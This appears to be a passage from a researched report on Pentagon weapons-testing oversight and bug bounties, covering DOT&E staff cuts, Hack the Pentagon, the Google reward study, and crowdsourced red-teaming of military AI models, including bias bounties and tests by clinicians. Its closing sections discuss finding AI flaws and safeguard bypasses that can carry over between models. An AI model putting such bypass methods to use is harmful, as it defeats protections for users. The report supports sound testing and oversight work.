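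Other findings have led to repairs. DOT&E identified deficiencies in the mine-resistant vehicles that protected American troops from roadside bombs, and the Pentagon improved the vehicles. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross credited this work with saving more than 2,000 lives. That is presumably the number saved by the vehicles overall, and the improvements would account for only some of them.

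The protection is weaker for the military personnel who carry out the tests. They "ultimately answer to the service", Grazier told Responsible Statecraft, and he suggested that some senior officers hope to work for the manufacturer after they retire. Such officers have reason to prefer an easy test. DOT&E can resist this pressure only if it has enough staff who know the weapon well and can recognise a test that is too easy.

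### Hegseth's reorganisation

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. He wrote that an internal review had found functions that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and he expected the changes to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office had to end its contractor support within seven days, Military Times (2026) reported.

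The concern about speed is reasonable, since soldiers who wait for a new weapon must fight with the old one. In November 2025 Hegseth said he meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". But the Pentagon can still issue an imperfect weapon whatever DOT&E finds, and the findings let commanders know what risk they are taking. Independent assessments have also found that the office's testing does not cause undue delay or expense, according to Responsible Statecraft.

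The projected saving of $300 million equals 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion that the Pentagon later proposed to spend in 2027. It would still be worth having if the office did nothing useful, but Hegseth's department did not give Congress the review he had relied on. Warren and Norcross were still asking for it in a second letter in August 2026 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They also asked who had calculated the saving.

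Some press reports described the cuts as retaliation for DOT&E's decision to put Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile shield, on its oversight list. The Pentagon denied a connection. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that opposes Golden Dome, argued in Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) that officials know the shield's space-based interceptors will do badly in realistic tests. In August 2025 DOT&E dropped several missile-warning programmes that could support the shield, but it dropped dozens of unrelated programmes at the same time.

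This evidence does not establish why Hegseth signed the order, but the effect on other officials may not depend on his motive. Anyone at the Pentagon who believed the reports could conclude that scrutinising a favoured project is dangerous.

### Counting what the office lost

GAO examined the consequences between January and June 2026. The published figures differ partly because people counted different things.

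| What the figures count | Whose count | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | Military Times, from GAO's briefing | 126 | 30 |
| Authorised civilian posts in the offices listed in GAO's appendix, added up | GAO | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes on the oversight list, by fiscal year | GAO, from DOT&E data | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) |
| Programmes on the list in August 2025 | Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren | 251 | 157, after 94 removals |
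| Programmes on the list in August 2025 | POGO | 251 | 152 |

Only 106 of the 126 posts were filled when Hegseth gave his order, according to Breaking Defense. The gap between 126 and 89 may reflect two directorates that the reorganisation abolished. A figure of 94 staff, which also circulated in 2025, was apparently a count of people that included military officers, whom GAO left out.

The later recovery was uneven. The cyber assessment programme fell from ten posts to five and then rose to nine, while the land warfare team fell from 19 to four and recovered only to five. GAO learned of particular gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, the jamming and deception of radar and radio.

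GAO's totals for the oversight list imply 92 removals, which The Straits Times rounds to 90. Warren and Norcross counted 94 in one part of their 2025 letter and 99 in another, and 99 matches POGO's totals. Breaking Defense reported that the list had 173 programmes before the cuts, but GAO's table shows 173 as the number left afterwards. The public list may omit classified programmes, which would help explain why GAO's totals are higher.

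None of these counts measures lost oversight exactly. DOT&E removed some programmes because testing had finished or because the services had cancelled or merged them. In other cases it decided that oversight was no longer necessary, though Warren and Norcross asked whether it had shortened the list to suit its smaller staff. Some programmes that stayed on the list received only live-fire review, as Defense-Aerospace noted, so the remaining total overstates how much the office still does.

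DOT&E removed the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, intended to replace or supplement part of the Black Hawk helicopter fleet, from its oversight list. The Army wanted to speed up the programme before testing was complete, so it lost an outside check when it had most reason to discount a bad result.

Congress had trouble learning which programmes were on the list. On 5 August 2025 the Pentagon told Warren that it held 251. Two days later DOT&E published the shorter version, dated 31 July, before the Pentagon's reply to Warren. Warren and Norcross suspected that the Pentagon had deliberately given them an outdated number. Slow communication between two offices could also explain it, but in either case legislators cannot ask why a programme was dropped if they do not know that it was.

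### Weapons outside the office's view

Many new weapons now follow the middle tier of acquisition, which skips some of the usual steps to get prototypes and new equipment to troops sooner. In fiscal year 2024 Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to oversee more of these efforts. By February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. The law that defines the office's duties does not explicitly cover middle-tier efforts.

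DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. They did not identify a service that had done so. But an acquisition route with little independent testing gives programme offices an opportunity like the one some used before 2014 to avoid cyber assessments.

The action officers also warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. The officers had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know well. When work on a support contract stopped, they went about two months without access to test data held by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation. They also had less of the secure space they needed to work on classified programmes.

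The staffing figures and the period without data give some support to the action officers' warning, though the officers have an interest in saying that their office needs more people. GAO reported no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a flaw that the smaller staff had missed. But such a case would be hard to find so soon, because a missed flaw may go unrecorded until it causes an accident or a defeat.

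The office lost influence as well as staff. Its deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of civil servants, which gave them roughly the standing of a two-star general in dealings with the military. Hegseth's order abolished those posts. DOT&E then asked lower-ranking action officers to serve as deputies on top of their other work, and a general can more easily ignore a junior official who asks for a harder test.

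### The reports leave the public website

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to the unclassified annual reports. Readers would need a Common Access Card, the Pentagon's identity card, which requires an FBI background check. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure" and argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities.

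Warren accused Henninger of breaking a promise. At Henninger's nomination hearing in 2025, Warren had asked for a commitment that the reports would tell the public as much as possible about problems with weapons. Henninger had replied, "Yes, Senator. To the maximum extent possible." That answer allowed an exception for security, but hardly one that covered every report since 2000.

Williams thought the two publication laws left no room for the restriction. "I don't see how it can be circumvented without involving Congress," he told Bloomberg. Even if the Pentagon is right about AI, that would be an argument for asking Congress to change the law.

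The Pentagon had taken the reports offline once before, after the attacks of September 2001. Tom Christie, the director at the time, later explained the reasoning to the Center for Public Integrity: "why advertise that our weapons don't work". His remark fits both a wish to protect soldiers and a wish to avoid embarrassment. Christie came to favour putting the reports back online, because the law already allowed a classified version for sensitive details. Reporters could still get printed copies, and Bloomberg used one for a story about delays in testing the F-35. The Straits Times describes the earlier removal as brief, but the reports were still offline after Christie left office in 2005.

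Also in 2026, Pentagon officials blocked the public release of GAO's annual report on the F-35, for the first time since the series began more than 20 years ago. They labelled it "Controlled Unclassified Information", a category for material that is not secret but whose distribution the government restricts. The Pentagon cannot cut GAO's staff, because GAO works for Congress. But GAO needs Pentagon information to assess the fighter programme, which is expected to cost $1.6 trillion, and the Pentagon can use the label to keep GAO's findings from the public, though not necessarily from Congress.

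### Whether AI makes old test reports dangerous

The argument about AI has some merit. An intelligence analyst can combine individually harmless facts into a damaging one. The analyst might learn from one report that a radar overheats, from another that a missile depends on that radar, and from a third that the repair will take until 2028. Finding such links across 25 volumes and hundreds of programmes used to take experts many hours of reading, but a language model can do much of that work quickly. A fact that was safe to publish in 2005 may therefore be less safe to publish now.

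China and Russia could already afford the expert readers, however, so the change helps poorer adversaries more. Any adversary could also have copied the reports while they were public, so restricting the reports afterwards does little to protect the weapons they describe. POGO found that on 17 August anyone with the address could still open the files on the same Pentagon website, because DOT&E had removed only the links. POGO then posted its own archive.

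A stronger case could be made for withholding details from future reports. The Pentagon has not published an example of a profile that AI could build from the old ones. It could test the claim by giving a red team the public reports and a capable model, then asking officials with clearances whether the result would help an enemy more than the reports themselves. Without such a test, the Pentagon could use the same argument to withhold almost any unclassified record of a flaw, since it applies equally to budget documents, contractors' brochures and GAO's reports.

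AI would also help honest readers of the same reports. A congressional aide could ask a model which flaws had appeared in every report on a weapon for ten years, which few aides would have time to check by hand.

The Pentagon could respond to the danger with a narrower restriction, such as delaying publication to allow time for repairs before the public learns the details. But Congress decides each year how many weapons to buy. If a service buys 50 flawed aircraft a year, a two-year delay means it buys 100 more before voters hear of the flaw. Any delay also needs a fixed end date. Withholding the finding until the flaw is repaired would be worse, because a programme office that never repaired it would never face publication.

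Redaction could protect the details while leaving the overall finding public. Voters need to know that a radar fails too often, but not which frequency defeats it. The Pentagon tried this in 2022, when DOT&E withheld information on 22 programmes from the public edition of its report and put it in a controlled version. Grazier protested at the time, calling the label a "pseudo classification" and saying that the office had given in to the services. The Pentagon abandoned the practice after a public backlash.

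An article in Responsible Statecraft (2022) inferred from what the report lacked that the office had left some analysis unwritten because it knew what the services did not want to discuss. The extent of this self-censorship is uncertain because the evidence is indirect. It is also harder to detect than redaction, which readers with access can find by comparing the public and controlled versions. Redaction would be more trustworthy if someone outside the services did it and Congress could check the reason given for each gap.

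If only Congress received the reports, its members would still have the formal power to stop a purchase but less reason to use it. A senator whose state builds a weapon could approve it without having to explain the test results to voters, and independent experts could not point out what committee staff had missed. Access is currently slightly broader than this, because soldiers and contractors with access cards can also read the reports. That helps the people who use a weapon, but it also lets the manufacturer read the evidence while many of the weapon's critics cannot.

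The Pentagon could publish each verdict promptly and delay only the details that would help an attacker. This would keep most of what the public reports provide, but somebody would have to judge individual findings, which takes more staff than putting every report behind a login.

### Dependence on the Secretary of Defense

DOT&E's legal independence protects what its director may say to Congress, but not the office's budget, staff or website from the department whose weapons it criticises. The Secretary can leave the director free to report every flaw and still remove the people who would have found them. The office then makes fewer findings, and Congress has no suppressed ones to demand.

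This weakness predates Hegseth. Congress can protect the office, but has sometimes put pressure on it too. The arms industry's allies in Congress tried and failed to abolish it in the defence bill for fiscal year 1996. A draft provision for fiscal year 2015, which also failed, would have required the office to ensure that its work did not unnecessarily slow programmes or raise their costs. That would have given managers of delayed programmes an argument against the testers.

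After Hegseth's order, Congress required the Secretary to request "sufficient" money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, but left the Secretary to judge how much is sufficient. The Pentagon has since proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal year 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft. By May 2026, DOT&E had also not sent Congress a report on the effects of the reorganisation, which was due within 60 days of a spending law's enactment.

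GAO asked legislators to consider more specific protection for DOT&E. They could write middle-tier and classified programmes into its mandate, decide whether its director has enough authority over staffing and senior posts, and support a government-run store of test data so that access does not end when a contract is stopped. Moving DOT&E out of the Pentagon would free it from the Secretary, but it could lose the close access to tests that makes its findings useful. A minimum staff set by law would be a simpler safeguard.

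The elections of 3 November 2026 made such changes more likely. Democrats won both chambers, and Jack Reed, who had called the cuts "reckless and damaging", is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). BillSponsor lists a section on DOT&E's deputy directors in the House version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the two chambers were still negotiating the final text at the end of November.

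The Pentagon has not said whether future annual reports will be public. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in March, so the next should be ready in early 2027. If it does not appear, the new committee leaders can then hold hearings.

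## Hack the Pentagon: legal permission and payment for outside hackers

A Secretary of Defense can cut DOT&E's staff but has no such power over hackers outside the government. Many of them look for vulnerabilities anyway, for a living or for fun, but until 2016 the Pentagon gave them no way to report what they found. In a Department of Defense article that June, Defense Secretary Ash Carter admitted that there was "no reporting mechanism or pathway" and that hackers sometimes faced legal hurdles. In the reporting model, such a hacker had nothing to gain and a large D, because reporting a flaw could mean confessing to a crime. Hack the Pentagon, the US government's first bug bounty, reduced the legal risk and added a reward.

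### How the 2016 pilot worked

The Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists Carter had set up inside the Pentagon, won approval for the pilot in January 2016. It then had to settle with the department's lawyers how to pay bounties and check hackers' backgrounds, and whether government employees could collect rewards. In March it signed a contract with HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, some hackers feared the Pentagon wanted their personal details for a database, and registering with a private company helped ease that fear. HackerOne could also quickly hire a private firm to do the background checks.

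From 18 April to 12 May, participants had legal permission to use specified techniques against five public websites, which carry news, pictures and broadcasts. The first report arrived after 13 minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016). HackerOne triaged the reports by removing duplicates and judging which of the rest described a real vulnerability. Hackers earned a bounty only if their report was valid and unique.

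A repair team stood by and fixed vulnerabilities almost as fast as the reports came in. The organisers held a daily call with every office involved, and had agreed beforehand what to do if a hacker attacked something outside the five sites. About a month after the pilot ended, Carter wrote that the department had fixed everything the hackers found. That was a better record than GAO found in some weapon programmes, partly because websites are much easier to patch and partly because the Defense Digital Service had arranged for repairs before it invited reports.

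### What the pilot's figures can show

HackerOne recruited 1,410 participants. More than 250 of them sent at least one report, and together they sent 1,189, of which 138 (11.6 per cent) were valid. Somebody therefore had to read between eight and nine reports for each valid one. The pilot cost $150,000, or about $1,090 per valid report. Roughly half of the money went to the hackers, or about $540 per valid report.

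The Pentagon estimated that a commercial audit would have cost more than $1 million, but the comparison with the $150,000 contract is rough. Nobody commissioned the audit, so nobody knows how many vulnerabilities it would have found or how serious they would have been. The contract price also leaves out the salaries of the lawyers, organisers and repair team. An auditor can work through a system methodically and state which parts seem sound, whereas hackers look where they expect to find flaws, so a page without reports may not have been tested.

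Even if staff time had tripled the cost, the pilot would have cost less than half the estimate. The hackers also found 138 vulnerabilities that the Pentagon's earlier penetration tests had missed.

In a HackerOne brochure, Chris Lynch, who ran the Defense Digital Service, described the attitude he was trying to change: "I'm done with being afraid to know what our vulnerabilities are." The officials who avoided cyber tests of their weapons had shown the same fear. A bounty reduces that fear only if someone senior has already decided to look for vulnerabilities, as Carter had.

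### Permission without payment

The bounty lasted less than four weeks, and a hacker who found a vulnerability in June again had no authorised way to report it. On 20 October 2016 Carter signed a memo that put the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center in charge of a lasting disclosure programme, according to the centre's *VDP 2021 Annual Report* (2021). The programme opened in November and allowed anyone in the world to test the department's public websites within stated rules and report what they found. It offered a safe harbour but no money. In January 2021 the Pentagon widened the scope to all its publicly accessible systems, according to the centre's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* page. The centre thanks hackers with tweets and titles such as report of the month, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, mentions a prize that included a sweatshirt.

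In about the first year, nearly 650 hackers from more than 50 countries reported 2,837 valid vulnerabilities, by HackerOne's count. The flaws were in nearly 40 parts of the department, and reviewers rated more than 100 of them critical or high severity, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Helped Pentagon Patch Thousands of Flaws*.

The number of valid reports may be a little high. The U.S. Digital Service's *Hacking the Pentagon* puts the total received at nearly 3,000, which would mean that almost all of them were valid. The following year the programme handled 4,013 reports, of which 2,836 (71 per cent) led to repair work, according to CyberScoop.

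By about the same time, the paid bounties had attracted more than 2,000 hackers, who had found a little over 400 vulnerabilities. The unpaid programme had found roughly seven times as many, but it covered every public website all year round, while each bounty covered a few systems for a few weeks. The comparison shows that hundreds of people would help without pay once the Pentagon told them they could, but it cannot show that payment is useless.

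The programme received its 50,000th report on 15 March 2024, according to Collins in *US Department of Defense claims to have flushed out 50,000 vulnerabilities*. The headline wrongly calls the reports vulnerabilities, as does the DoD Cyber Crime Center's own newsletter, *Bug Bytes April 2026* (2026), which labels a total of 59,698 reports "vulnerabilities since launch". Of these, 33,086 (55 per cent) were actionable, meaning that they called for some repair.

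That second total is 1,251 higher than the figure in the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes February 2026* (2026), although the centre counted only 107 actionable reports in all of April. The centre may have reclassified old reports or changed how it counts.

### What payment added in Hack US

During Hack US, from 4 to 11 July 2022, the Pentagon paid for reports of critical and high-severity vulnerabilities within the scope of the disclosure programme. It received 648 reports, of which 349 were actionable, according to The Record's *Pentagon bug bounty program turns up nearly 350 vulnerabilities*. The department paid $75,000 in bounties and $35,000 in bonuses and awards, or about $315 per actionable report, not counting HackerOne's charges.

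The disclosure programme received an average of about 130 reports a week between its launch and March 2024, so the paid week brought in about five times the usual number. The event also had a deadline and publicity, and hackers who knew of it in advance could have saved up reports for the week when they would be paid for them. Nobody ran a similar week with the same publicity but no prizes, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to payment.

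Paganini (2022) notes in *US DoD announced the results of the Hack US bug bounty challenge* that 139 of the 267 participants had never taken part in the disclosure programme before. Those 139 could have reported vulnerabilities at any time in the previous five and a half years. Some may not have heard of the programme, but payment probably attracted people whom permission alone had not.

Paid events are also easier to lose than legal permission. The Pentagon has since dissolved the Defense Digital Service and handed Hack the Pentagon to the DoD Cyber Crime Center. The centre's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) says it has submitted a paper requesting money for the programme in the fiscal year 2028 budget cycle.

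### Defence contractors and the UK Ministry of Defence

Carter had also wanted contractors to open their systems to outside testers. In 2021 the DoD Cyber Crime Center and a Pentagon security agency set up a 12-month pilot for small and medium-sized contractors. Hackers sent 1,019 reports and found more than 400 vulnerabilities. The center estimated that this had saved taxpayers $61 million, or about $150,000 per vulnerability, presumably assuming that attackers would otherwise have exploited many of them.

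The scheme that followed is voluntary, so firms that expect embarrassing results can decline to join. The DoD Cyber Crime Center promises firms that it shares no data externally. This makes joining less risky, since a rival cannot use the findings against the firm, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the firm acted on them. The centre's annual report lists 128 actionable reports for the scheme and 39 vulnerabilities "successfully mitigated (to date)". If both figures cover the same period, firms had mitigated fewer than a third.

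Britain's Ministry of Defence also runs an unpaid programme through HackerOne. It promises to answer a report within five working days and aims to finish triage within ten, according to ITPro's *MoD launches bug bounty programme*. Hackers may ask about progress no more than once a fortnight. They must not disrupt systems, alter data, take more data than they need, trick staff into revealing passwords or demand money for a report.

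The British safe harbour offers limited protection. The ministry says it will not seek the prosecution of anyone who reports in good faith and follows its policy, but the policy gives no permission to break the law. A hacker therefore relies on the ministry's restraint, and a company that runs a server for the ministry might not show the same restraint. In July 2026, American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies published joint guidance on running disclosure programmes (NSA, 2026). The guidance includes safe-harbour wording for other organisations to adopt, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

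### How hackers respond to a higher reward

Hack US compared paying hackers with not paying them, for one week. Google has better evidence on the effect of reward size. In July 2024 it raised rewards in its main bounty programme, after barely changing them since 2013. The highest posted reward for the most sensitive services, where a vulnerability could have global impact, rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for the least sensitive group did not change.

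Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared what hackers found before and after the rewards changed. All six researchers were affiliated with Google, which explains their access to its records and means that nobody independent has checked the data. They counted 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 hackers between January 2023 and December 2024. For comparison, they followed two smaller Google programmes whose posted rewards stayed the same, with 367 vulnerabilities from 199 hackers. They excluded findings from special grants or live events, and stopped at the end of 2024 because other companies raised their rewards in 2025 and AI tools for writing reports became popular.

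Their main measure is elasticity, the percentage change in the number of vulnerabilities found divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the average reward is associated with a 50 per cent increase in vulnerabilities found. At an elasticity above 1, the number found rises by a larger percentage than the reward.

| Type of vulnerability | Found per month before | Found per month after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
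|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit (reports of exceptional quality) | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Top tier (most sensitive services) | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The monthly numbers in the last row are calculated from the published shares. The row's interval is so wide because Google had been receiving about one top-tier vulnerability every three months, so a few more or fewer in the earlier period would have changed the elasticity a great deal. Even so, the bottom of the interval is well above 1. The interval for high-merit reports runs from below 1 to far above it, so the data cannot settle whether those reports increased by a larger percentage than the reward.

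Higher rewards had much less effect on the number of high-severity vulnerabilities found. The average reward for these more than tripled, from $2,292 to $7,558, and hackers found 55 per cent more. Google's monthly bill for this group rose by about $93,000. If the higher reward caused the whole increase in discoveries, that money bought between five and six extra vulnerabilities a month, at roughly $17,000 each. The extra ones cost more than twice the new average because Google also paid the higher rate for those it would have received anyway. A large company may consider $17,000 cheap, but a ministry with a fixed budget for bounties would soon run out of money.

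The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them was unusually productive, and hackers already looking for flaws in Google's products shifted towards the top tier. The middle tier's share of all finds fell by about half. Higher pay seems to have shifted skilled hackers between targets more than it increased the number of participants. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants are "incidental" researchers who come across a vulnerability and need only enough money to make writing it up worthwhile, while a minority hunt professionally and choose targets by what they pay.

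It is harder to say how much of the change the rewards caused. Besides the before-and-after comparison, the researchers tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, assuming that finds would otherwise have continued along their previous trend. They found a statistically significant jump for the top tier but not for high-merit reports, high-severity vulnerabilities or the total. The test could miss a real effect if hackers needed months to find anything. On the other hand, new code may have put more vulnerabilities within reach around the same time. The researchers also could not rule out changes in the offers of exploit brokers, who pay far more than any bounty for certain kinds of vulnerability.

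Another weakness of the elasticities is that they use the average reward paid, which depends on what hackers happen to find as well as on the posted rewards. In the two comparison programmes, that average rose by 76 per cent although the posted rewards had not changed. The direction of the top-tier result is convincing, but the figure of 7.24 is too unreliable for another organisation to use in planning its budget.

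### Competition between programmes

A hacker who moves to Google for the money may leave another programme. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne with data up to February 2016. In most of them, hackers found many bugs at first, then fewer over time in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, they find about 40 per cent as many bugs in the tenth week as in the first, and about 20 per cent as many in the last week of the first year.

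The researchers suggest that each hacker has a particular set of skills, finds the vulnerabilities that suit those skills, and then runs out. Later finds pay more on average, but not enough to make up for the falling chance of another one, so hackers do better by moving to a new target. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing programme. The effect was weaker for older programmes, although the researchers had expected them to be affected most.

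Maillart and colleagues also found that a 10 per cent increase in hackers was associated with about 11 per cent more flaws found. They advise organisations to keep recruiting new people and direct them to recently changed software, rather than retain those who have already done well. The newcomers in Hack US fit that advice, as does the decline in reports to the Pentagon's unpaid programme, from an average of about 570 a month up to March 2024 to about 315 a month in the first four months of 2026. Other causes could explain the decline, including better security. Maillart's study covers only public programmes that disclosed their rewards, and has no data on hours worked.

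### What outsiders cannot reach

The DoD Cyber Crime Center's annual report lists weapon systems among those its programme helps to harden, but the programme covers only publicly accessible systems, which excludes most weapons. Some of the paid bounties have included internal systems. Classified networks and the missiles, ships and aircraft that GAO wrote about are still left to cleared testers. Carter thought there was good reason to keep many systems closed.

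These programmes also don't pay insiders who already know about a flaw. An engineer who has worried for two years about a factory-set password gets nothing for reporting it, while a student who guesses the password may get $500. Rewards for insiders need separate rules. Outside hackers can still influence the engineer's superiors, because they make an unreported vulnerability more likely to be discovered. But this applies only to systems that hackers are allowed to test, and managers know which systems those are.

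Many flaws are not vulnerabilities. Hackers testing a website will not discover that a radar misses small drones in rain, and the UK policy excludes reports of flaws that nobody could exploit. Most of these programmes would also exclude an AI model that gives unreliable answers without being attacked, and bounties for AI behaviour have to define a valid finding differently.

### How an owner can look open while understating flaws

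The owner of a system decides what hackers may attack. The first bounty covered five sites that distribute news and pictures, and the next, Hack the Army, concentrated on websites that support recruiting, as the Department of Defense announced. Those were sensible places to begin, but an official who wanted good publicity and no trouble would have chosen similar ones. Readers cannot tell from a press release about hundreds of repaired vulnerabilities which systems were outside the scope.

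The owner, or a contractor it pays, usually judges the reports as well. Google's reviewers can close a report because the product is working as intended, or because the company accepts the risk. Either reason can be honest, but both are convenient for an owner who does not want to pay for a repair. An owner can also benefit from a lower severity rating. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the Pentagon allows a system's owner seven days to deal with a critical vulnerability, 21 for a medium one and 60 for a low one. An owner who could get a critical vulnerability rated as low would gain 53 days without hiding the flaw.

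The UK ministry wants to coordinate any publication with the hacker after the repair, which protects users in the meantime but leaves the timing largely to the ministry. A hacker who disagrees may have little recourse, because anyone who publishes without agreement risks losing the safe harbour. Companies face the same temptation to delay publication, and they can make silence a condition of payment.

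Having a disclosure policy does not guarantee an effective programme. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General explains that a Homeland Security directive requires every federal agency to have such a policy. Its *Audit of the Department's Vulnerability Reporting and Resolution Program* (2025) found that Commerce had set up a programme but that it was "not fully effective".

Owners could make it harder to underplay flaws by publishing what they exclude from scope, how many reports they reject and why, and how long repairs take at each level of severity. An outside auditor could then re-examine a random sample of closed reports. The Pentagon's monthly newsletter gives totals and a breakdown by severity, which is more than many organisations publish, but it omits repair times.

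### Machine-written reports

These programmes all rely on reports taking some effort to write, and language models have largely removed that effort. Suppose a report has a 1 in 200 chance of earning $500. Its expected value to the sender is $2.50, which is too little for an hour's work but plenty for a minute's. If staff need 20 minutes to dismiss each report, 200 of them take about 67 hours. Wang and colleagues say that an influx of "slop", plausible-looking reports written with AI tools, greatly increased reviewers' workload in 2025, sometimes to a critical degree. *Policy Pulse* wrote in July 2026 that disclosure on this scale was overwhelming software maintainers.

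It is unclear from the Pentagon's figures whether language models have increased the share of worthless reports. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes July 2025* (2025) lists about half of the month's reports as unactionable, compared with 61 per cent the following February and 60 per cent in April. Language models may have caused the rise, but the centre gives no cause, and the number of reports has been low by its own past standards. Almost nine in ten reports to the 2016 pilot also failed, long before language models could have written them. Unpaid programmes may be less exposed to worthless reports because they offer senders only a title or a sweatshirt.

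Better models change the problem but don't shrink it, because they also find real vulnerabilities, and somebody has to confirm and repair each one. Maillart and colleagues suggested that managers cut rewards when submissions overload them, but judging by Google's experience, the professionals would be the first to leave. An owner could instead demand a working demonstration with every report, or accept reports only from hackers with a record of valid ones. The second rule would save reviewers a lot of time, but it would exclude newcomers like David Dworken, who was still at high school in 2016 when Carter singled out him and one other successful hacker.

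## Paying outsiders to find flaws in military and frontier AI

A reviewer can usually check a reported software vulnerability by repeating the hacker's steps. This is harder with a language model, which may answer the same question differently each time, so the reviewer may get a correct answer even though the report was accurate. The Pentagon and the companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", models have still paid outsiders to look for AI flaws, and have had to decide which reports to accept.

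### Proving a flaw that appears in 2 per cent of runs

Suppose a model that summarises medical notes leaves out a patient's allergy in 2 per cent of runs. A reviewer who runs the model on the reported note ten times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no failure, and may reject the report in good faith. The table shows how many runs are needed to support different claims, assuming the runs are independent.

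| Claim | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| The failure occurs at all (50% chance of seeing it) | 35 |
| The failure occurs at all (95% chance of seeing it) | 149 |
| The failure rate, to within about one percentage point | about 750 |
| A repair has halved the rate to 1% (80% chance of detecting the change) | about 2,300 before and 2,300 after |
| A repair has cut the rate below 0.1% (95% confidence, if no run fails) | 2,995 |

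Reading 750 summaries at two minutes each takes 25 hours, so a $500 bounty would pay $20 an hour, and only if the company accepted the report. It would take the reporter less time to submit a few failures and let the developer measure the rate, but the developer would then be measuring a flaw in its own system. Reporters can also mislead, for example by trying 1,000 notes and submitting only the one that went wrong, which doesn't show that the failure is common. A report should therefore give the number of attempts.

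The same arithmetic applies to repairs. A developer who changed nothing would still pass a ten-run retest 82 per cent of the time, and even 149 clean runs show only that the rate is probably below 2 per cent. A repair may also work only for the reported note, so the retest should include notes that the repair team has not seen and check for new errors, such as allergies that the patient doesn't have. Somebody has to set the acceptable rate before the retest, or the developer can declare whatever rate it achieved good enough.

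The acceptable rate of omissions depends on how the summaries are used. A hospital that summarises 10,000 such notes a day would get 200 omissions at 2 per cent and ten at 0.1 per cent. It might tolerate ten if doctors always read the full note before prescribing, but not if they relied on the summary. The developer may not know whether doctors read the full note, and so cannot judge on its own how severe the flaw is.

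A single flaw can also affect several companies, because many products run on a model that another company built, and a method that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat a rival's. Companies that share flawed software code can often install the same patch, but each AI developer may have to find its own fix. A bounty run by one developer does not alert the others to the flaw.

### The 2024 bias bounty and the one Congress requested

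In January 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) invited the public to look for bias in language models. The exercise ran from 29 January to 27 February and began with open-source chatbots, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). The software firm ConductorAI ran it with Bugcrowd, a bounty company. Inside Defense reported that participants needed no coding experience and could earn money from the Pentagon based on evaluators' scores.

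Scoring suits bias reports better than a yes-or-no test of validity, because bias is usually a matter of degree. But scoring also makes payment harder to predict. A hacker who can read another user's files knows he has found a flaw, while a participant who thinks a chatbot is unfair to older recruits must wait to learn whether an evaluator agrees.

The launch announcement, published by HSToday, said a second exercise would "soon follow". The CDAO's news list records the launch but no results or second exercise by mid-July 2024. A Pentagon release from January 2025, reposted by OrangeSlices AI as *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, called the paid exercise "valuable". The office may have circulated the findings internally, but there is little public evidence of what the spending achieved.

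Congress had asked for something closer to Hack the Pentagon. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2024 became law five weeks before the bias bounty opened. The act required the CDAO, if money was available, to develop a bug bounty within 180 days for the foundation models that the Pentagon was integrating into its work. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which developers build products. The office also had to brief Congress, but could choose whether to run the programme.

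The 180-day deadline passed in June 2024, and the CDAO's news list shows no such bounty by mid-July. This does not prove that the office ignored the law, which only requires it to design a bounty. The office could have complied with an unpublished plan, without learning of any flaws.

### Clinicians as testers

The CDAO announced the results of another crowdsourced test on 2 January 2025. Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit, had asked more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from across the military to compare three popular language models in two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’*, the participants were anonymous volunteers and used fictional patients. The test produced more than 800 findings.

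The Pentagon described the 800 findings as "potential vulnerabilities and biases", and any of them might turn out to be a duplicate, a rare accident or a difference of clinical opinion. Most reports to the 2016 Hack the Pentagon pilot failed triage, so the 800 findings are not comparable with the pilot's count of valid reports.

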